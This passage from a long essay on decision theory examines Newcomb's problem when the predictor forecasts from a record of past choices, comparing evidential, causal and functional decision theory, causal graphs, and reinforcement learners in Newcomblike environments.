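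Johnston and colleagues illustrate how to get that evidence with body mass index (BMI). Some people consult a dietician, others a sports coach, a general practitioner or a surgeon, and some consult nobody. These groups probably differ in how and why they try to lose weight. Suppose that people who reach the same BMI nevertheless have the same death rate in every group. The natural explanation is that mortality depends on BMI, however a person reached it.

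The conclusion could be wrong if the differences between groups happened to cancel. Surgery might be more dangerous than dieting, for example, while surgeons' patients were healthier by exactly the amount needed to hide this. The third assumption, *absolute continuity of conditionals*, rules out such coincidences on the grounds that separate causal mechanisms aren't precisely tuned to one another. In the proof, hidden circumstances that affect the outcome could go undetected only if the probabilities satisfied a particular polynomial equation. The solutions form a set of measure zero, so under the assumption they have probability zero.

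The main theorem assumes that the agent's act has precedent, that there is no fine-tuning of this kind, and that the outcome is independent of the group *Z* once *X* is known. Under these assumptions, *X* and the outcome follow the same response function in the old data and in the agent's own case, so the agent can treat its act as an intervention on *X*.

Johnston and colleagues admit that this is difficult to apply. Data can show only approximate independence, but the theorem requires exact independence. The hidden circumstances might also affect the outcome without having influenced *X* in the old data. The groups could then agree even though the agent's own act had a different result. They suggest comparing predictions from observational data with experimental results to see how often the inference works. Even so, the theorem improves on simply appealing to similar agents, because it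 specifies what must be similar and gives the agent something to check.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

An agent could ignore all this and do whatever has worked best in similar situations, a rule called the *law of effect*. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that in a series of Newcomb-like problems this rule leads to EDT, because over enough rounds the average payoff after an act approaches the expected payoff given that act, which is what EDT maximizes. The rule has the advantage that the agent can observe these averages, whereas it can never observe what the other choice would have yielded.

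What the rule recommends depends on which past situations count as similar. Take a predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and an agent that has in fact repeated its last choice 90% of the time, switching equally often in both directions. Its payoffs look like this:

| Previous choice | Payoff from one-boxing | Share of one-boxing rounds | Payoff from two-boxing | Share of two-boxing rounds |
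|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | 90% | $1,001,000 | 10% |
| Two-boxing | $0 | 10% | $1,000 | 90% |
| Average | $900,000 | | $101,000 | |

The previous choice has the same role here as severity had in the hospital example. One-boxing has paid $799,000 more on average, but two-boxing has paid $1,000 more after either previous choice. The agent will one-box if it averages over all its rounds, but it will two-box if it compares only rounds with the same previous choice, at least if it ignores the effect on later boxes. If it starts choosing by coin toss, the averages will change to $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

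The check proposed by Johnston and colleagues would show this agent that it shouldn't treat its choice as an intervention and read the effect off the raw averages. The agent can group its one-boxing rounds by what it chose two rounds earlier. If it one-boxed then, it also one-boxed in the round between about 98.8% of the time, so one-boxing now has paid about $988,000 on average. If it two-boxed then, the average is $500,000. The payoff isn't independent of the earlier choice given the current one, so something besides the current choice must be affecting it.

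Researchers have also studied computer programs that learn in this way. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes early experiments that tested standard learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned the actions with the highest expected utility.

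Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give a more general treatment in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They consider environments where the reward depends on the agent's action and also directly on its *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the experiment might favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, other drivers may start cutting them off, so the days of the experiment aren't exchangeable with the days after the cars go on sale.

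In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with the same probability *p* that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing, and the transparent box contains 5. One-boxing pays 10*p* on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10*p*, so two-boxing is better by 5 under any fixed policy. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward for each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explore another. If such a learner has almost settled on one-boxing, the opaque box is nearly always full, so when the learner explores two-boxing it gets 15 instead of 10. It raises its estimate for two-boxing and starts to choose it more often, and the box is then usually empty. Two-boxing now yields only 5, but one-boxing yields nothing, so the learner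 has no reason to switch back.

They prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable in a strong sense: given that policy, every action it takes must be at least as good as any alternative. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action that looks best. In their Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only policy ratifiable in this sense, and it pays half as much as always one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring may remain a one-boxer because it never finds out what two-boxing would have paid.

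This result is compatible with Oesterheld's because the two predictors are different. The predictor in Bell and colleagues' version responds to the policy, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Exploration, like the doctor's coin, therefore breaks the correlation between the act and the contents of the box. If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, even when the agent explores, the correlation remains. If that accuracy is high, one-boxing pays more on average, and a value-based learner will learn to one-box.

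A record-based predictor is closer to the one in Bell and colleagues' version, because it can't use an agent's past choices to predict when the agent will explore at random. Suppose the agent has a stable policy of one-boxing with probability *p* and draws each choice independently. A predictor that copies the previous choice then fills the box with probability *p*. A value-based learner that ignores its previous choices and the effect of a choice on later rounds will learn that two-boxing pays more. If it keeps track of its last choice and values later rewards, it can learn that one-boxing fills the next box.

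Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death will be waiting in the one where he predicts the traveller will go. Bell and colleagues show that a constantly exploring learner could settle only on an even mix of the two cities. A learner that always gives most of its probability to one action can't adopt that mix. When it favours one city, that city becomes more dangerous, so its past payoffs poorly predict the next one. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, Bell and colleagues' simulated learners kept cycling between actions, and the cycles got longer over time.

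The source of the reward can matter too. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of each action. The agent's behaviour then depends on two decision theories, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score.

An agent can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by learning the value of whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work has usually found that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on their analysis with an agent that evaluates policies more directly. The agent represents its uncertainty by a set of possible environments instead of a single probability distribution, and plans for a pessimistic estimate of its payoff.

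A learner that tests whole policies also needs long trials when the predictor uses a long record. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if more than half of the last 100 choices were one-boxing, and the agent has two-boxed in all of them. If the agent switches to one-boxing, the box will be empty for the first 51 rounds and full from then on. In a 50-round trial, one-boxing would earn nothing and two-boxing would earn $50,000, so the learner would abandon one-boxing two rounds before it earned the first million.

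## Telling a shared decision procedure from a confounder

A predictor that forecasts from past choices can be right 90% of the time because agents still reason as they did before, or because some trait influences their choices without entering their reasoning. The difference matters to an FDT agent, which counts a correlation only if its own decision procedure is the source, but not to an EDT agent, which considers only the evidence its choice provides.

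### Three graphs with the same data

Suppose that in every case the agent's past choices determine the record, and the record determines the forecast. Causal graphs can still differ in what lies behind the choices:

- shared procedure: past choices ← procedure → present choice
- trait: past choices ← trait → present choice
- replacement: past choices ← old procedure → new procedure → present choice

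In the shared-procedure graph, the agent ran the same function in every recorded game and is running it now. In the replacement graph, the agent changed its function after the last recorded choice, but its old way of thinking influenced which new one it adopted. For example, someone who had always one-boxed on instinct may have read about several decision theories and picked one that recommends one-boxing.

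*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives two examples of traits a predictor could use. In one, Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. In the other, the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle not to pick the box up. A record-based predictor wouldn't need to know about the trait. If the transparent box was also green in earlier games, the agent's weakness for green will already have produced a record of two-boxing.

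A liking for green belongs in the trait graph only if it works like a reflex. If the agent weighs the pleasure of owning a green box against the money, the liking is one of the goals its decision procedure takes into account and influences the choice through deliberation. A trait can also be a proxy for a decision procedure, as being Scottish would be if Scottish schools taught functional decision theory.

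Now suppose 1,000 agents each have one past choice on record. Half of them one-boxed, half two-boxed, and 90% of each group make the same choice today. Any of the graphs can produce these figures:

- Half the agents run a procedure that returns one-boxing and half run one that returns two-boxing. One in ten of each kind slips today and does the opposite.
- Half the agents can't resist green and the other half don't care about it. One in ten of each kind acts out of character today.
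- Every agent has replaced its procedure since the recorded game. Nine in ten of each kind picked a new one that gives the same answer as the old.

A predictor that expects a repeat is right 900 times in each case. For an EDT agent that can't see its record, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, whichever graph is correct. A longer list of choices wouldn't distinguish the shared procedure from the trait, because swapping the two labels wouldn't change any of the probabilities.

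More detail about each game might help. If the transparent box was red in one of the recorded games, agents with a weakness for green would probably not have taken it. But even detailed records can't reveal a change of procedure that came after the last recorded game.

### What would have changed the forecast

The graphs differ in what would have happened if someone had intervened. The table shows how many of the 1,000 agents the predictor would have expected to one-box.

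| Change | Shared procedure | Trait | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Before the recorded game, all agents adopt reasoning that favours one-boxing | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Before the recorded game, all agents bind themselves to one-box in every game | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the recorded game, all agents adopt reasoning that favours one-boxing | 500 | 500 | 500 |

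The most direct way to distinguish a shared decision procedure from a confounder is to ask whether the forecasts would have changed if someone had changed the agents' reasoning before the recorded game. They would have, unless a trait was driving the choices. The question is about something that didn't happen, like how many patients would have died if all of them had received the drug, so the observed frequencies don't answer it without causal assumptions.

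Changing an agent's reasoning after the recorded game does not affect the forecasts in any of the graphs. An agent that starts in the shared-procedure graph and then changes how it decides is then in the replacement graph. So when we ask what would happen if "the procedure" were different, we have to say whether we mean the function the agent ran in the past, the one it runs now, or a single function it ran both times.

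### Paying for a commitment in advance

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) contains an earlier version of the precommitment argument that Yudkowsky and Soares used against the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky uses it there to answer Nozick, who asked why one-boxers who are willing to follow the dominance argument in cases with a gene don't also follow it in Newcomb's problem.

In Yudkowsky's example of a gene case, chewing gum protects everyone against throat abscesses, but gum-chewers die of them more often because a gene leads to both the abscesses and the chewing. He answers Nozick that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before Newcomb's predictor examines it, but would not bind itself to avoid gum.

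The philosopher Simon Burgess also divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor finishes gathering its information. He thinks the agent should commit itself to one-boxing during the first stage. In the second, he thinks it should take both boxes, though it can no longer influence most of the money.

With a record-based predictor, the scope of the commitment matters as well as its timing. Suppose one of the 1,000 agents, before the recorded game, doesn't know how it will choose in either game. Leaving aside what it wins in the recorded game, it can expect

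- $500,500 without any commitment, since the box is full half the time and the agent collects the extra $1,000 half the time;
- $1,000,000 if it binds itself to one-box in both games;
- $500,000 if it binds itself to one-box only in the second game.

The agent would pay up to $499,500 for the commitment that covers both games and nothing for the one that covers only the second. Yudkowsky's predictor foresees an agent's choice equally easily whether or not the agent has made an irrevocable resolution. A record-based predictor can't detect a resolution until it affects a recorded choice, however early the agent makes it.

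The agent's willingness to pay is also weaker evidence of a shared procedure than it may seem. A binding commitment strong enough to overcome a weakness for green would change the record in the trait graph too, so the agent would pay $499,500 there as well. The payment shows that the agent's acts influence the forecast, but not that deliberation produced those acts. The test works better when the predictor checks the trait itself. If the predictor checked only nationality, the agent wouldn't pay for a commitment to one-box, because the commitment couldn't change the agent's nationality.

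### Deliberating afresh

We could try fresh deliberation on the present choice, which we can't do with the changes in the table. Experimenters could pick half the agents at random and ask them to set their habits aside and work through the problem in writing before choosing.

If a shared procedure explains the correlation, the agents should reach the same answers as before, and the predictor should still be right about 90% of the time. It might do slightly better, since agents who write out their reasoning may make fewer mistakes. If a liking for green explains the correlation and writing lets the agents control it, the predictor's accuracy should fall. It would fall to 50% if the agents' conclusions had nothing to do with their liking for green.

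A fall in accuracy would be good evidence of a trait or habit that bypasses deliberation. But continued high accuracy wouldn't prove that the procedure is shared. People who badly want the green box may find the dominance argument more convincing, so the trait could keep the forecasts accurate by influencing their reasoning. The agents might also have switched to new procedures that usually give the same answers as the old ones, and the experiment can't distinguish this from keeping the same procedure.

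Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, suggest a related check, which is whether people who act specifically to get the good outcome actually get it. In the smoking case, people who would otherwise smoke but abstain to lower their risk of cancer carry the gene just as often as smokers do, so they have the same rate of cancer and less pleasure. Their reason for abstaining screens off their choice from the gene.

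If the predictor forecasts from past choices, a one-boxer's result depends on when it adopted its reason for one-boxing. An agent that has always one-boxed because one-boxers get rich will find the box full, but an agent that two-boxed in every recorded game and switches today for the same reason will find it empty. A study that pooled these agents would show one-boxers doing quite well on average without showing that a two-boxer would gain by switching.

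### Features the agent can control

MacAskill used the Scots, the green box and a predictor that knows the agent's past acts to argue that predictors needn't run or represent the agent's algorithm. Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replied in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Vaniver advises one-boxing if the predictor uses features that you can control by deciding whether to one-box, because one-boxing then makes it more likely that the predictor fills the box. If the predictor uses features you can't control, such as nationality, Vaniver advises two-boxing, because you gain the extra $1,000 either way.

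This test gives a sensible answer for nationality, but it is ambiguous for past choices. The agent controlled each entry in the record when it made that choice, but it can't control any of them now. If "can control" covers only what the agent can still affect, the agent can no more control the record than its place of birth. If it covers everything that follows from the agent's decision procedure, whenever the agent ran it, the record may count as a controllable feature in the shared-procedure graph. The test therefore restates the disagreement about subjunctive dependence in plainer language without settling it.

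Vaniver makes a similar point about the formal theory, that a simulation is just one realistic way to make a forecast depend on a decision, and FDT can handle others. The hard part is turning an English description of the problem into a graph of what depends on what.

Another reader of the critique proposed asking how easily you could make the predictor wrong. If Scots usually one-box, a Scot who two-boxes will fool a predictor that looks only at nationality, but a two-boxer can't fool a predictor that has simulated them. An agent with a long record of one-boxing will one-box again if it runs the same deterministic function on the same information as before. Whether it could fool a record-based predictor by two-boxing, as the Scot does, depends on whether we imagine changing only today's act or the function behind all its acts.

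### Where to put the decision in the graph

Decision theorists have several ways to draw these distinctions formally. Most start from the Causal Markov Condition, a rule connecting causal graphs with probabilities. As Stern explains in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, it implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have learned about something that both of them affect. A graph with only the arrows

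choice → payoff ← forecast

therefore can't represent Newcomb's problem. The choice and the forecast would be independent, so the predictor would do no better than if it ignored the agent.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, adds a Disposition node with arrows to the action and the prediction. To represent FDT, Topper replaces Disposition with FDT(*x*), the output of the agent's decision function on the problem *x*, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's graph. In the corresponding graph for the smoking gene, FDT(*x*) has an arrow only to smoking.

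Topper's first graph is compatible with either a shared procedure or a trait, because a disposition could be a decision function but could equally be a weakness for green. In the second graph, Topper replaces the disposition with the decision function, assuming that the decision function is responsible. Topper justifies this by saying that the predictor analyses how the agent makes decisions, but a predictor that forecasts from a record of past choices doesn't do that. An arrow from FDT(*x*) to its forecast therefore needs a separate argument. Topper, like Yudkowsky and Soares, has no method for detecting such dependencies from raw data.

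In a 2012 paper arguing that causal decision theorists should one-box, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn extends CDT so that an agent's model of its situation also includes the causes of its own act, such as its intentions. An intention can affect a predictor's forecast as well as the act. This explanation works most naturally if the agent forms its intention before the forecast. A record-based predictor could respond to a standing intention that had already guided the recorded choices, but an intention formed today comes too late to affect the forecast.

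MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli used mechanised causal graphs in 2023 to compare decision theories, and these graphs make the timing easier to see. Each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, which is how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, while an FDT agent intervenes on the rule.

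In the graph, we can give the past and present choices separate rule nodes. If the procedure is shared, the two nodes always have the same value because they represent one function. If a new rule has replaced the old one, the values can differ, and the old rule may influence the new one but not the reverse. A reflexive weakness for green is an ordinary variable that affects both choices. Whoever draws the graph has to specify whether there is one rule or two, but can't use the notation to find out which is true.

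### Choices as interventions

Stern develops a version of CDT that gives the same advice for all of these graphs. Like Glymour and Meek, Stern has the agent treat its options as interventions. An intervention to one-box has no connection with the procedure, the trait or the record, so the agent two-boxes. Stern suggests that agents must think of a genuine choice as uncaused by the factors they are considering, even when it isn't. A CDT agent therefore doesn't need to find out which graph is correct. An FDT agent would object that this leaves out the most important part of the problem, where its choice comes from.

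Stern also describes correlation that arises from learning about a common effect, called a *collider*, rather than from a shared procedure or trait. If Fiona gets food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at unrelated restaurants, then learning that lunch was safe should make her more suspicious of dinner. The safety of one meal is independent of the safety of the other, but the two become correlated once she knows she is ill.

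In Newcomb's problem, whether the forecast is correct depends on both the forecast and the choice, so it is a collider. If the organizers publish only the games in which the predictor was right, choices and forecasts will match perfectly in the published data, even if the predictor tossed a coin every time. An agent should therefore find out how the predictor's track record was compiled before using any of the three graphs to explain the correlation.

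Colliders are also a problem for the idea that interventions carry no information about the past. In one of Stern's examples, you look into an infallible crystal ball and see that your front door will be broken tomorrow. A burglar plans to break into one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood, chosen at random. If you kick the door down yourself, that explains the damage, and the probability that the burglar chose your house falls to 1 in 1,000. But kicking the door has no effect on where the burglar goes, so a CDT agent should not kick it down.

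The same thing could happen in Newcomb's problem if a reliable oracle announced that today's forecast will prove correct. Given that information, an intervention to one-box would guarantee a full box. Stern proposes updating as though something independent of the agent's choice had made the announcement true. The correlation then disappears, and CDT recommends two-boxing again. But the agent no longer simply conditions on what it has learned, and Stern admits that this could be the start of a new argument against CDT.

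### Could the link itself be causal?

So far we have assumed that the present choice doesn't cause the forecast. Price and Liu question whether a causal decision theorist is entitled to that assumption in Newcomb's problem. They start from a 1954 example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett imagines discovering that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. He thinks it would then be rational to go on saying "Click!", even though someone posted the letter the day before.

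Price and Liu add a tuppence charge for saying "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Saying nothing saves tuppence whatever the envelope contains, but people who pay get no bills. Dummett called the link "quasi-causal" in 1954, and ten years later he was willing to speak of backwards causation. If the link counts as causal, CDT itself recommends paying, and by the same reasoning it recommends one-boxing.

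A two-boxer will want to reject this use of the word "cause", but Price and Liu argue that every way of doing so raises a problem. If she relies on an independent criterion, such as that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why it should determine what is rational in a case where everyone agrees that one-boxers end up richer. If she instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as a means to an end, she can't use causation to settle what is rational in Newcomb's problem, because that is the point in dispute.

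Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, supports this view with an analogy. Suppose a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis thought you should believe the ball rather than stick to a probability of one half. Ned Hall preferred to say that the chances themselves are strange in such a case. Price proposes to treat causation the same way, so that Newcomb's problem becomes a case of strange causation and the conflict between EDT and CDT disappears. He would one-box in the most "supernatural" versions and agree with causal decision theorists in more realistic ones.

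Dummett's reasoning fits poorly with a predictor that counts past choices. He required that the regularity have no other causal explanation, but ordinary causes fully explain this one. Past choices produced the record, the record produced the forecast, and the agent's old habits or reasoning persist today. If saying "Click!" really is sufficient to keep bills out of the envelope, as in Dummett's case, it should work even when the speaker tosses a coin to decide whether to say it. The predictor's regularity disappears under the same test, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between one box and two will find the opaque box full equally often either way.

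The best case for a causal reading is an agent with a shared procedure and a hidden record. Agents like this who one-box do get rich, and the reason they act on is the reason they get rich. But if one of them reads its record, its choice no longer gives it any evidence about the box, even though the box, the predictor and the procedure are unchanged. On Price's view, the choice would presumably count as a cause of the million before the agent looks but not afterwards. Stern reports that Price accepts that causal dependence varies with what an agent knows, and that few if any causal decision theorists follow him. Those who don't will say that only the agent's information has changed, and that its choice never influenced the box.

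## Whether a forecast from the record depends subjunctively on the choice

Under FDT, the forecast depends subjunctively on the agent's choice only if the output of one function determines both, though the choice need not cause the forecast. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives one sentence, between his examples of the Scots and the green box, to a predictor that simply knows how you acted before.

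### MacAskill's objection and the replies

MacAskill argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats all three forecasts as mere statistical correlations, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. A predictor only needs to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem, and he thinks most ways of doing so are like these three. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for the theory.

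MacAskill considers two replies that defenders of FDT could make. They could say that running a similar algorithm is enough for subjunctive dependence, but a predictor who knows only that you are Scottish isn't running anything similar to yours. Or they could insist that the forecast depends subjunctively on your decision even without a similar algorithm. MacAskill answers that nobody can check this without an account of subjunctive dependence, and that FDT without one is "a promissory note".

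Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on a draft of the critique, suggested accepting that the agent should two-box in these cases. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the box's contents, from functional ones, in which the contents depend on the agent's decision function. Some problems are functional without being evidential, such as those where the agent can already see the money, so he expects others to be evidential without being functional. He also doubts that we should want to one-box when the predictor's method is very weak. The researcher Stuart Armstrong says more bluntly that two-boxing is of course right in the Scots case, because nationality determines the contents.

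MacAskill answers that FDT then loses its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor simulated you or used some other method.

That is true of the case as people usually state it, but they may change their minds once they know how the predictor makes its forecasts. If it fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, no English one-boxer has ever found the million. An EDT agent that knows it is English takes both boxes too. So the argument that one-boxers get rich is persuasive only if someone who switched would have met a different forecast. A record is harder to judge than a nationality, because the agent's own choices produced it, and the agent may have made them the same way it is choosing now.

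### A calculator's log

Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator example can be adapted to argue for dependence. Suppose a calculator has worked out 6288 + 1048 forty times, and someone has logged the answer, 7336, each time. A clerk who can't add reads the log and forecasts that the calculator will display 7336 next time. The clerk hasn't simulated the calculator, but the forecast still depends on the sum, because if 6288 + 1048 had come to something else, the log would contain that number and the clerk would have forecast it.

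A logical link connects the function to each old display, and a causal link runs from the displays to the log and then to the clerk. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both kinds of link, as their examples of the distant calculators and the scribe show. They also write that an FDT agent can't imagine her decision function returning one output today and another tomorrow on the same input. So if an agent ran the same function on the same input in every recorded game, supposing that the function returns two-boxing means supposing that it did so in those games too. The record and the forecast would then have been different.

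This answers the complaint that a tally represents no reasoning. It doesn't have to, because the agent reasoned when it made the recorded choices. A record can even avoid an objection that applies to a model. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that a predictor's algorithm will presumably differ a little from the agent's. He thinks there is no fact about what this other function would return in the impossible world where the agent's own function returned something else. But an agent's earlier self may have run exactly the same function, in which case there is no second function for the objection to apply to.

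An accurate log doesn't prove dependence, though. The calculator was pink on all forty occasions, so we can also correctly predict that it will be pink tomorrow, but its colour has nothing to do with any sum. Likewise, if the display has jammed at 7336, forecasts from the log will be perfectly accurate even though the calculator is doing no arithmetic.

### The same function on a different input

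In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal statement, an agent's choice depends on its beliefs and on everything it has observed, and these change between games. An agent in its fifth game, for example, remembers four earlier games, while in its first it remembered none. Strictly speaking, then, its past choices were outputs for different inputs, and a function's value at one input is a separate mathematical fact from its value at another.

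Let *f* be the agent's decision function, *x* its input in a single recorded game and *y* its input today. The predictor fills today's box if *f*(*x*) was one-boxing.

| Recorded choice, *f*(*x*) | Today's choice, *f*(*y*) | Today's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | One-boxing | $0 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

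If *x* and *y* are the same, the two choices must match, and the FDT agent one-boxes to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If they differ and the agent holds *f*(*x*) fixed while varying *f*(*y*), two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whatever the recorded choice was.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would rather have the agent choose a whole policy, a mapping from observations to acts. But an agent that chooses *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) together will one-box while the predictor is recording and two-box afterwards, as the CDT agent did in the two-round game.

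The argument from the calculator's log therefore works only if the two inputs count as the same. Requiring them to match in every detail would be too strict, since even perfect twins sit in different rooms. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post suggests a way to relax this requirement. Suppose an agent in a red room plays a prisoner's dilemma with a twin in a blue room, and the agent's reasoning ends in "cooperate". If we swap "red" and "blue" throughout that reasoning, every step remains valid, so the same procedure must also return "cooperate" in the blue room. This derives one output from the other without our having to judge which impossible world is closest.

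The same argument applies if the agent remembers earlier games but doesn't use those memories in its reasoning. If it would go through the same steps whether it remembered four games or none, then if it reached a different conclusion today, it would have reached a different conclusion in the earlier games too.

The argument fails when the agent's reasoning uses the difference between today's game and the earlier ones. An agent that thinks "this is the last game, so no predictor will read today's choice" is reasoning in a way it couldn't in the earlier games. It gains $1,000 by noticing that this is the last game, so a competent agent usually will. A forecast from the record depends subjunctively on today's choice only if the agent runs the same procedure as before and that procedure treats today's situation like the recorded ones.

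### Five kinds of evidence from past choices

A computer program restarted from the same saved state before every game meets this condition, since it has no memory of earlier games and receives the same description of the boxes each time. A defender of dependence will say that the whole record follows from the output the program is computing now, so the program should one-box. It's hard to see why a list of the program's own answers should count for less than a simulation of it, though a critic can still object that nobody modelled the program. If the program is deterministic, its record will be all ones or all zeros. A mixed record such as 1101 shows that the procedure or the input changed, or that chance played a part.

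A record of choices in other problems makes a much weaker case for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the predictor knows only that the agent returns lost wallets. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what happens to FDT's advice on one problem when we suppose that it gives different advice on another. If we can hold its advice about wallets fixed while varying its advice about Newcomb's problem, the record doesn't depend on the choice between one box and two. If we can't, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

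Soares gives a reason to think that some outputs vary together. He distinguishes a person from the much smaller algorithm that the person uses for simple decisions. Someone who could never guess what picture you would draw might still easily predict that you'll one-box, because that forecast requires only the smaller algorithm. If a single calculation leads you both to return wallets and to leave the $1,000, your past returns are outputs of that calculation. But people also return wallets out of sympathy or to protect their reputation. A CDT agent with those motives would return every wallet and still take both boxes. So a correlation between honesty and one-boxing isn't enough, and the defender has to identify the shared calculation.

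If the agent has changed its procedure since the last recorded choice, both sides should agree that the forecast doesn't depend on today's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent asks what would happen if its current decision process reached a different conclusion, and that process didn't produce the record. An agent that adopted FDT only this morning should therefore take both boxes.

There is an exception for agents that change their method without changing the function. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives the example of two sorting programs that work through a list in different ways but always return the same result. An agent that finds a faster way to do the same calculation is similar. But even if the old and new procedures both happen to return one-boxing, we still need a reason to think that if the new one had returned two-boxing, the old one would have too.

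The predictor could also use a list of other people's choices. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor that checks whether you had a professor who two-boxed, and he takes FDT to recommend two-boxing in that case. Demski thinks other people's choices are sometimes less independent of yours than this suggests. Suppose one Scot in ten grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale is part of why you two-box. If you had one-boxed, the others who grew up with it might have one-boxed too.

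This matters only if the count is close. Say the predictor has a list of 100 Scots, ten of whom read the tale, and fills your box if more than half of the 100 one-boxed. If 46 of the other 90 one-boxed, the ten readers determine whether your box is full, because the total is 56 if they one-box and 46 if they don't. If 60 of the 90 one-boxed, the box is full whatever the readers do, and you should take both.

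In a stranger example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz intends this as an objection, since FDT agents in this case have much worse lives than CDT agents. The example also shows that subjunctive dependence comes from sharing a decision function, not from being the same person. A parent who ran an FDT agent's procedure on the same problem is more relevant to the agent than choices the agent made before changing procedures.

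Finally, the agent may have made their past choices out of habit. Someone who reaches for the opaque box without thinking is like the jammed calculator. If they deliberate today, their conclusion has no bearing on those choices, which they made without deliberating.

A defender of dependence can reply that many habits began as conclusions. If someone worked through Newcomb's problem once and has one-boxed automatically ever since, all their later choices copy the result of that one calculation. If today's deliberation repeats the calculation, the record depends on its result. The origin of a habit therefore matters for predictions about people, who rarely apply a decision theory directly. MacAskill says that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT and relies almost entirely on rough heuristics. To decide whether a record like his depends on a present choice, we would need to know where the heuristics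 came from.

### Transparent boxes and visible records

In all five cases the agent might not know what the predictor had read. An EDT agent that knows its whole record two-boxes because its choice gives it no new evidence about the forecast. That isn't enough reason for an FDT agent to two-box, since an FDT agent sometimes leaves money behind even when it can see what is in the box.

The standard example is the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor put in the million only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, but an FDT agent leaves the $1,000, because the forecast depends on what the agent's decision function returns when it sees two full boxes.

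Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the agent always takes the $1,000 if the million is missing. Before the agent looks,

- a policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010;
- a policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

*Updateless choice* means choosing the policy that is best by the probabilities the agent held before its present observations. An updateless agent can respond to what it sees, but when it compares policies, it still counts the situations that its observations have ruled out. MacAskill raises the worry that such an agent ignores evidence, using the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. That person surely shouldn't order avocado. Demski replies that "order whichever I turn out to like" was already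 the better policy before the tasting.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for leaving the $1,000. CDT and EDT agents would commit to leaving it if they had the chance beforehand. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, whereas an FDT agent never expects to lose by looking. Agents who would take both boxes almost always find the million missing. Schwarz replies that whatever the boxes contain, an agent standing in front of them gets $1,000 more by taking both. FDT agents come out ahead only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see a million.

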